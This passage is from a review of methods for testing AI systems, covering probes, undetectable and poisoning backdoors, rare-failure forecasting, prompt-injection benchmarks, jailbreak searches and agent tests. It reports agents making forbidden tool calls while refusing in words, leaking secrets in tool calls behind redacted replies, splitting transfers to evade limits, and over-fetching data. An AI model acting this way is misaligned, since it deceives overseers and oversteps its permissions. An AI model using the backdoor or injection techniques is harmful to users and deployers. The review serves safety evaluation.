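Srivastava's white-box tester has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and reports whether the hidden condition is on. The probe correctly flags a share α₁ of the inputs that turn the condition on and correctly passes a share α₀ of the rest. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect probe. The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk to within ε_R, and accepts a probability η of missing that target. Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

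18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

for inputs from real deployment, and the same number of test inputs. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. With ε_R and η both at 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 inputs of each kind. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, does not appear in it, which seems to be a decisive advantage over black-box testing.

However, Srivastava gives only the white-box tester samples from real deployment. A black-box tester with the same samples could average the harm scores of the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, about 740 real inputs are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. The white-box tester also has to score replies for harm, so the probe only adds work for this task.

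Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebraic error. Suppose the condition is on in 10 per cent of real uses, and harm occurs always and only when it is on, so the true risk is 0.10. With the 90 per cent probe, the "corrected" estimate settles at about 0.012, no matter how many deployment samples the tester collects. The plain average of harm scores does not have this problem.

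Without deployment samples, the probe has little to detect. If 1 test input in 10,000 turns the condition on, a probe that wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary inputs raises about 1,000 false alarms for each genuine case. The theorem does not cover other uses of white-box access, such as searching for inputs that would turn the condition on, and these may be more valuable. In Srivastava's comparison, the decisive advantage is contextual access, meaning knowledge of how the system is really used.

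### Backdoors that survive inspection

Srivastava's bounds apply to models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may not resemble them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that white-box access also fails in some worst cases. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and secretly sells applicants a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. Checking the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor.

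Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. A black-box tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Unlike in Srivastava's cryptographic case, a tester with the weights can't construct a trigger either, because the weights contain only the public key. The tester might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They also showed how to build a network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves both the network and its backdoor unchanged.

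The second construction makes even the presence of a backdoor undetectable. Some simple networks start from random weights, called random features, which training then combines. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the bank's own data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who could efficiently tell the backdoored network from a normal one, even with all the weights and training data, could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

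This second result covers certain classifiers with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The company activates this backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so, unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy the pattern and use it themselves. Inspecting the finished model would not protect the bank, but it could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers for training itself and requiring proof that the company used them.

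Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker cannot hide an equally strong backdoor in a language model by adding bad examples to its training data if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

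Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The easy rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, and the hard rule combined all 16 with secret weights. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attackers' models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. On the hard rule, both scored close to 50 per cent, which is chance level. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

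These results suggest that Srivastava's cryptographic case is less likely to arise through ordinary data poisoning, though an attacker who can edit the weights directly could still build it. The results are less reassuring for someone looking for the furniture shop's odd phrase. A single phrase is a very easy rule to learn, but the defender first needs examples that contain it. In another experiment, Kaneko used a white-box search to propose likely triggers. It worked well when the backdoor required up to eight particular strings in the same message, but most runs failed at ten. Kaneko also gave the search the exact reply that the backdoor produced, a large advantage that a real tester would lack.

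### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

For failures that nobody has deliberately hidden, testers can get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it draws a harmful reply, which reveals near misses that a single harmless reply would not show. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

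They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then plot the ten highest scores against their rarity on a logarithmic scale. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents roughly a one-in-1,000 query and the second highest a one-in-500 query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, suggests that these points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the one-in-100,000 query, which the test probably did not include.

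Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent over a wider range of test sizes. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, while those of a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low in 72 per cent.

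Even a good forecast of the worst query misses the risk that builds up across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, and found that it could be high even when every individual probability was low.

Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments were grey-box, because they calculated the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities. A black-box tester has to estimate that probability by asking each question many times. In a smaller black-box experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million replies in all. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Asking more questions can therefore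 replace token probabilities, but it takes a very large number of replies.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the highest scores must stay close to a straight line well beyond the test, and that the test must include the kinds of query that will prove most dangerous. They checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, in one example by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had mostly used queries that a model wrote from a fixed instruction, which may have made the tail of their score distribution unusually regular.

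Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model very little reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The method is suited to developers, since an outside tester who used it would be assessing an altered model. It also carries the usual danger of training a model to pass a test.

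White-box access greatly reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how likely a particular question is to draw a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues added a direction to each model's activations that made harmful replies more common, and sampled from this altered copy. They then used importance sampling, which weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts for one hundredth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5 per cent chance of including one such failure.

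*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied importance sampling to inputs, drawing more often from those likely to produce the target output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance given the one before.

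All these methods still need queries that resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. This narrows the gap between ε and δ on which Srivastava's passive bound depends. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For that release, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, though it did better on most of the categories that changed substantially.

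Outside testers rarely have private conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is a modest loss for testers with only public data and black-box access, although the graders in this comparison could also read the model's private reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

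Simple replay will usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the biased sample. But if a new model can do things its predecessors could not, the old conversations may never trigger the failures that matter most.

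## What do chat tests miss when the system can use tools?

A tool-using system works in a loop. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's agent where her refund is. The program around the model sends it her question, the system prompt and a description of each available tool. The model writes a structured request, such as "look up order 4417". The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another request or a reply. It may open the return note, issue the refund and send an email before replying to the customer. Hossain and colleagues trace this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, an early agent design that spread quickly.

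A tester who talks to the model without its tools sees none of the steps between the request and the final result, and each step can fail differently.

### Where the loop can go wrong

The model receives the results of its tool calls as text, in the same stream as its instructions. A sentence in a customer's return note can therefore act like an instruction from the shop using the model, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. Pasting the note into a chat is a poor way to test for this, because the hostile text then comes from the user instead of a tool.

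Agents also tend to have more permissions than any one task requires. The shop's agent can refund every order because it serves every customer, so anyone who misleads it can use that power. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. An agent can also overreach without an attacker. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) included harmless control tasks in its tests of six leading models. In one, the user only wanted to know how one logging option was set. DeepSeek V3.2 looked it up, then made a second call that returned the system's entire configuration.

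Some harm consists of steps that each look innocent. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of logging in to a website, which is fine to help with unless it involves repeatedly guessing the password to someone else's account. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank that capped transfers at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. When asked to move $2,000, a model without tools replied that this exceeded the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

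Hossain and colleagues warn that attackers can poison the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and that the damage may become noticeable only after many intermediate actions. For example, if a customer gets the shop's agent to record on Monday that his refunds are pre-approved, the agent may act on that note on Friday. A tester who opens a new chat for every question will not see this delayed effect.

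A model's actions can also be harmful when its text is not. Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real social security numbers and passwords into its tool calls. Anyone reading only the reply would have thought the model was protecting the data. Incompetence also matters more when a system can use tools. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, points out that an agent with no bad intentions can still do harm by emailing the wrong person.

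### The same request as a chat and as a task

Kumar, Lau and colleagues built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, to compare how a model responds to the same harmful request as a chatbot and as a browser agent. The chat version might ask for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version supplies an address and asks the agent to write to it. For 77 of the behaviours, they made imitation websites so that no real person would receive anything. A judge model decided whether the agent had attempted the harm. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74 per cent as a browser agent. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent built on the reasoning model o1-preview attempted 63.

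*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure of success. Each of its 110 malicious tasks requires two to eight tools, and the agent scores points for carrying out the steps correctly, so a jailbreak that leaves the model confused scores few points. Some tasks also have chat-only versions. GPT-4o refused 73 per cent of these requests in chat and 50 per cent as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5 per cent in chat and 88.6 per cent as an agent, a difference of probably only three tasks, since all the published rates in this comparison are multiples of 1/44.

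Tools made more difference when Andriushchenko and colleagues added a simple jailbreak template. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refused 73 per cent of the chat requests but only 30 per cent of the agent tasks. But the smaller Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat under the same attack.

Other early results were similar. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them when used alone. It also cites a study in which running a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

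These comparisons changed several things at once, because the agent had a different system prompt and often a differently worded request as well as tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by adding them one at a time to AgentHarm's requests. They first told the model that it was an agent without giving it any tools, which made little consistent difference. Then they showed it the tools but asked it to reply in words, and finally they told it to act.

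| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, asked to reply in words | Refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
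| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, and part of the drop came just from showing them the tools. Chat results also poorly predicted agent results. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, yet one refused a tenth of the agent tasks and the other more than three quarters. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations still represented the requests as harmful, but with tools, it took a much higher degree of harmfulness to trigger a refusal.

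The final condition is somewhat artificial, because few real users would explicitly tell the model to carry out the request with a tool. The scoring also differed, with a judge model reading the chat replies and the researchers checking for calls to particular functions in the tool conditions. A model that tried to comply but made the call incorrectly may have been counted as refusing, in which case the true difference is larger than the measured one.

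In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat. Across five open models, the rate ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Command R's rate was low because it rarely used tools, not because it used them safely. It tried to use a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every attempt was unsafe. Unlike the chat prompts, the tool-enabled prompts named the tools to use, so some of the gap between chat and tool behaviour may come from the wording.

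The instructions given to a model can widen or shrink the gap between its behaviour in chat and its behaviour with tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 58 to 3 per cent when it was given an agent role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models a great deal. The share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe tool calls fell from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A tester whose system prompt differs from the deployed system's may therefore get very different results.

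There are some signs that the gap has narrowed since 2024. In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, refusals fell least in the four newest models (the two Gemma-4 models, Ministral-3 and gpt-oss), though they still fell by at least 15.5 percentage points in every model. But Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, was only about one percentage point behind those four, and eight models of different sizes cannot establish a trend.

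The evidence on the strongest commercial models is less direct. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, though it also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. Both reports compare the model with earlier ones rather than with its own responses to the same requests in chat, so they show that agents have improved, but not that chat tests now predict their behaviour well.

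### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can even refuse a request in its final message after trying to carry it out with a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and four other models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They recorded whether each model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message contained a refusal. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's final message contained a refusal in 266 runs, but the model had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. When the system prompt gave explicit safety instructions instead, this still happened with all six models, in about one run in 20.

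This result is less alarming than it first appears. The imitation tools returned everything they held, whatever the model had asked for, and the researchers scored the final message after all the tool calls. An agent that opened a file, saw that it was private and declined to pass it on would count as contradicting itself. Cartagena and Teixeira think this explanation unlikely for most of the contradictions under safety instructions, because 76 per cent of them involved a single forbidden call. But an agent that looked and then declined would also produce a single call followed by a refusal. Reading another customer's file is still a breach that a chat test would miss, but it is less serious than sending the file to a stranger.

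Their figures also show why a low rate of forbidden calls can mislead. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, against 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. Most of this advantage came from runs in which it used no tools, and an agent that does nothing would be of little use to the shop. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls at similar rates, between 11 and 24 per cent.

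In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it would not help get around security. It then requested four production credentials, including a database password, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The researchers had switched on a software layer that blocked these requests, but in another configuration of the same experiment, nothing would have blocked them.

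Testers therefore have to decide whether to count attempts or completed harm. Yu and colleagues ran their simulated bank in two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41 per cent of cases in the other. Yu and colleagues are right that a guardrail can hide a model's persistent attempts to break a rule, but these numbers are hard to interpret. The two versions were supposed to look identical to the model, and its output was deterministic, yet in the published example it split the payment in one version and tried to send the full amount in the other.

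The abstract reports perfect compliance without tools, but Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of text-only cases, depending on how the request was framed. With tools, its violation rate ranged from 0 to 76 per cent.

### Testing with hostile text

In the experiments described so far, the user asked for something harmful or at least forbidden. To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester gives the agent an innocent task and hides an instruction in something it has to read. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known set of such tests. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Combining these with a list of attacker goals yields 629 test cases. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill might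 also include an instruction to send money elsewhere.

Small programs then check the state of the simulated world. If the attacker's account has received the money, the attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent told the user. AgentDojo also records whether the agent completed the user's task, so that agents aren't rewarded for ignoring everything they read.

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers learn about it. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an agent-hijacking evaluation, based on AgentDojo, of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, while the strongest new attack, which the institute developed with British red-teamers, succeeded in 81 per cent. When the institute repeated its attacks, the average success rate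 across five attacker goals rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent over 25. Nasr and colleagues later got similar increases by adapting their attacks to particular defences.

A public competition that spring, run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, tested agents on a much larger scale. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios, either by talking to the agent or by planting text for it to read. Only around 3 per cent of their roughly 1.8 million attacks worked, which produced the 62,000 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. By early 2026 Anthropic was using it in its own system cards, alongside tests with attackers that adapt to the model.

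The number of attempts matters just as much in Gray Swan's later figures. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92 per cent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been over 99 per cent. Some scenarios were therefore probably much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will look for an easy one.

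The 2026 figures are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8 per cent against Fable 5, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 has since become Anthropic's most robust model on the external injection benchmark.

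This is real progress, and faster than anything in the chat-versus-agent comparisons. However, the 2025 and 2026 tests may not use the same attacks, so the fall from 33.6 to 2.0 per cent should not be read as a single trend. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. At a rate of 2.0 per cent, someone who could file 15 return notes with the furniture shop would still succeed in one scenario out of 50.

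### An agent tested from outside

None of these injection tests requires access to the model's weights. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested two agents using only a basic description of each system and its public interface. They ran each agent with four different underlying models. One agent was a restaurant receptionist with five tools, connected to a database of 500 invented reservations. The other was a stock adviser made up of three cooperating agents, which could read market data and place simulated trades.

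Their software generated 120 hostile scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk. Most were conversations of three to five turns. A privacy scenario might begin with a request for help finding contact information and end with a request for every customer's email address. A judge model checked each run against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had disclosed personal data without authorisation, and people reviewed the high-scoring cases.

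The receptionist gave out personal details on request and could be talked into changing bookings in bulk. Both agents scored about 56 out of 100 for governance, a category that includes pursuing a proxy goal at the expense of the real one. The stock adviser scored 65 for privacy. The testers found the receptionist's flaws through an ordinary chat window, but unlike in a chat test of the model alone, the window was connected to working tools and a database.

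A score of 56 means that the agents violated roughly 56 per cent of the criteria on average, with a small addition for findings that a person had confirmed. It is not an attack success rate. Kumar, Birur and colleagues also removed scenarios that drew no worrying response from a cautious baseline agent, which raised the scores. In at least one case, a model crashed during testing and received a risk score of zero, which partly explains the stock adviser's low average for access control.

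They conclude that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it. Two agents are too few to support this, especially since they differed in purpose, tools and software framework. One of their own results is evidence against it. With GPT-4.1-nano, the stock adviser reached 85 for manipulative or deceptive behaviour, against an average of 46 across the four models.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot assess flaws that require code analysis. In the furniture shop, for example, the refund limit might fail only when two refunds arrive in the same second. An outside tester would probably miss this, but a programmer reading the code might spot it at once.

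To find many of the weaknesses peculiar to agents, testers need a realistic environment, which chat tests lack and more access to the model would not supply. Someone with all the model's weights but no return notes, order database or payment system would still have trouble finding out whether a hostile note can trigger a refund. Tests in a realistic environment can also be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira's 17,420 runs cost about $120 in fees, not counting the work of building the tools and scoring rules.

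### How real does the environment have to be?

One objection is that these environments are unrealistic, so a test in them may reveal little about a real agent. Their makers partly agree. Kumar, Lau and colleagues note that their imitation websites contain only the functions each task needs, while real ones are more cluttered. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that synthetic tools make their tasks easier and less realistic, and they treat the results as a proxy for harm. In their forged-passport example, a dark web search immediately returns two suitable suppliers, whereas a real criminal's agent would have to deal with dead links and fraudsters.

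These simplifications bias the results in different directions. Tidy tools make an agent seem more able to finish a harmful task than it would be with real ones. A simulated world contains only the hazards its designers thought to include, so it can understate how many ways an agent might go wrong. Models that notice the simulation may also behave differently, a problem covered in a later section.

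How much a simulation limits a test depends on the flaw. As with Petri's simulated refunds, an imitation payment tool can test whether the model decides to send money, but not what the shop's software would do next. Simulations are also more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a flaw would appear in real use. If one model follows hidden instructions ten times as often as another in the same simulated office, it is probably the riskier choice for a real office, even if the exact rates would differ there.

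Some testers have used language models to simulate the tools, which makes it easy to cover unusual situations but adds another source of error. Cartagena and Teixeira mention one such system, ToolEmu, whose automated safety judge agreed only moderately with human raters. Tests with fixed tools and written scoring rules are more reliable, but each covers fewer situations.

Testers can also use live websites, with precautions. For the 23 BrowserART behaviours that needed the live internet, Kumar, Lau and colleagues started the agents from Google's search page or from sites with no real users, and watched every run so they could step in before any irreversible harm. This approach is slow and would be hard to extend to thousands of runs.

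A company that deploys an agent has a better option, because it can give testers a copy of its own system. The furniture shop could fill a copy of its order database with invented customers, connect the payment provider's test mode and let testers file as many hostile return notes as they like. The testers would not need access to the model's weights, and they would be testing the same refund code that real customers use. The copy would lack real customers' misspelt order numbers and years of earlier correspondence, so the shop would also have to watch the agent closely during its first weeks of real use.

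## What does a tester gain from software tools, source code and separate components?

A tester typing by hand might have 200 conversations with the furniture shop's agent in a week. Writing code would let the tester vary one detail at a time, such as the size of the refund or the language of the request, and run each version 1,000 times. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2 per cent of refund requests in English and 5 per cent in Polish. The difference would be clear from 1,000 conversations of each kind, but not from a handful of transcripts. After the shop tries to fix the problem, the tester can rerun the script and compare the results.

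FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs, described earlier, came from this kind of test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on a few harmful requests in each of five subjects, then ran only the promising ones on more requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in a subject.

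Timm and colleagues could estimate what each technique contributed by comparing success rates with and without it, because the random combinations varied the techniques independently. A person trying attacks by hand could hardly do this. Human judgement still helped a great deal. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert's 500. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The expert's attacks worked best on the same models and subjects as the random ones, so expertise made the search more efficient but didn't uncover different weaknesses. However, both sets used the same 67 techniques, which left the expert little room to find anything new.

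Testing on this scale also depends on automated scoring. When Timm and colleagues compared their graders with 600 human labels, the graders had counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successes. If these errors were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and miss the threshold, so the test probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which may be another reason why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood this test but not the UK government's testers.

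### An AI auditor with a calculator

A language model can write and run the test code itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do this. They used records from a large trial of stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

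Some of the flawed models underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a certain type of stroke. Others treated a known risk factor as protective. The rest had a sudden jump or drop in predicted risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159. Most of the flaws shifted predictions by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, enough to change a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 or 73 per cent.

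The auditor could run calculations and ask for the model's predictions for any patients it invented, but it could not see the weights or any files. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, and a program checked its reports against rules Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically after 12 tool calls and 16 minutes. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better described as 23 of 24 flaws found. A conventional script with no language model found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw. They also gave it a list of established risk factors, which the auditor had to supply from its own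 knowledge.

False alarms were a bigger problem. A program could check 1,089 of the auditor's 1,132 reports against the model, and 60 per cent of those failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 per cent to fail. Most of the failures described something real but small, usually a step in a model whose predictions naturally move in steps. The other 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all.

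In nearly every run that found the planted flaw, the auditor listed it first. But the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those runs. Someone who read only the top item would therefore usually be right about a flawed model but wrong about a clean one, and wouldn't know which they had. A tester can check each claim with a few more queries, and Liu and Yang recommend having a program do this before a person reads the list.

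They also repeated the audit on two neural networks with the weights loaded into the calculator. The auditor had to write a simplified formula that imitated each network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formulas scored an average of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This suggests that the weights add little to a description of what such a network computes. It does not show whether the weights help find flaws, because both networks were clean.

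Liu and Yang had reached a similar conclusion with simulated networks in *Computation, not weight access* (2026). Without tools, language models could read only small networks from their weights. With a calculator, they accurately audited networks of up to 38,401 weights, and they did equally well when they could not see the weights. Liu and Yang concluded that, for this task, "the useful capability is automated experimentation".

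These results probably do not carry over to language models. A stroke model takes 25 numbers and returns one, so an auditor can change one input while holding the other 24 fixed. The auditor could trigger even the rarest planted flaw, which affected the roughly 1 per cent of patients who were unconscious, by setting that input to "yes". A language model has no short list of inputs, and it may answer the same question differently each time. An investigator looking for the secret loyalties in *AuditBench*, or for the odd phrase that unlocks refunds at the furniture shop, first has to guess what to vary.

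### What source code adds

The best recent comparison of testing with and without source code comes from ordinary software security. It does not measure flaws in AI models, but much of a deployed assistant is ordinary software, including the code that pays out the shop's refunds. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 real business-logic flaws, in which an operation works as programmed but breaks a rule of the particular application. In one, a log-management program let a junior user create an access token for an administrator's account, because it checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for.

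Six AI systems searched for the flaws. In the black-box setting they could only use the running application, and in the grey-box setting they could also read its source code. Each system had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. Hidden software in the application recorded whether the forbidden effect had occurred, so a persuasive report alone did not count as a success.

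| AI tester | Flaws found without source code | Flaws found with source code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 35 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 28 | 7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 33 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Every system found more flaws with the source code, and the overall success rate rose from 11 to 18 per cent of attempts. The gain ranged from 3 flaws for Kimi to 18 for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues point out that MiniMax overtook Kimi once both could read the code, though only by one flaw. GPT-5.4's rise from fourth place to second is stronger evidence that a tester's black-box results do not show how well it would use more access.

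Together, the six systems found 41 flaws without source code and 58 with it. They found 22 only with the code and 5 only without it. Luck could easily account for those five, because there was only one attempt per setting, so they do not show that reading the code was a distraction. No system found the remaining 69 flaws, more than half the total, in either setting.

A tester who can read the code still has to work out what the application is supposed to forbid. Failure to do this was the most common cause of failed attempts, at 35 per cent. In one application, Kimi read code that stopped a running job without checking who had made the request, but it never tested whether one user could stop another's job. In another, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but missed that a certain user should not have been able to see an unpublished software release. The benchmark counts only the target flaw,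 so the success rates understate how many security problems the systems found.

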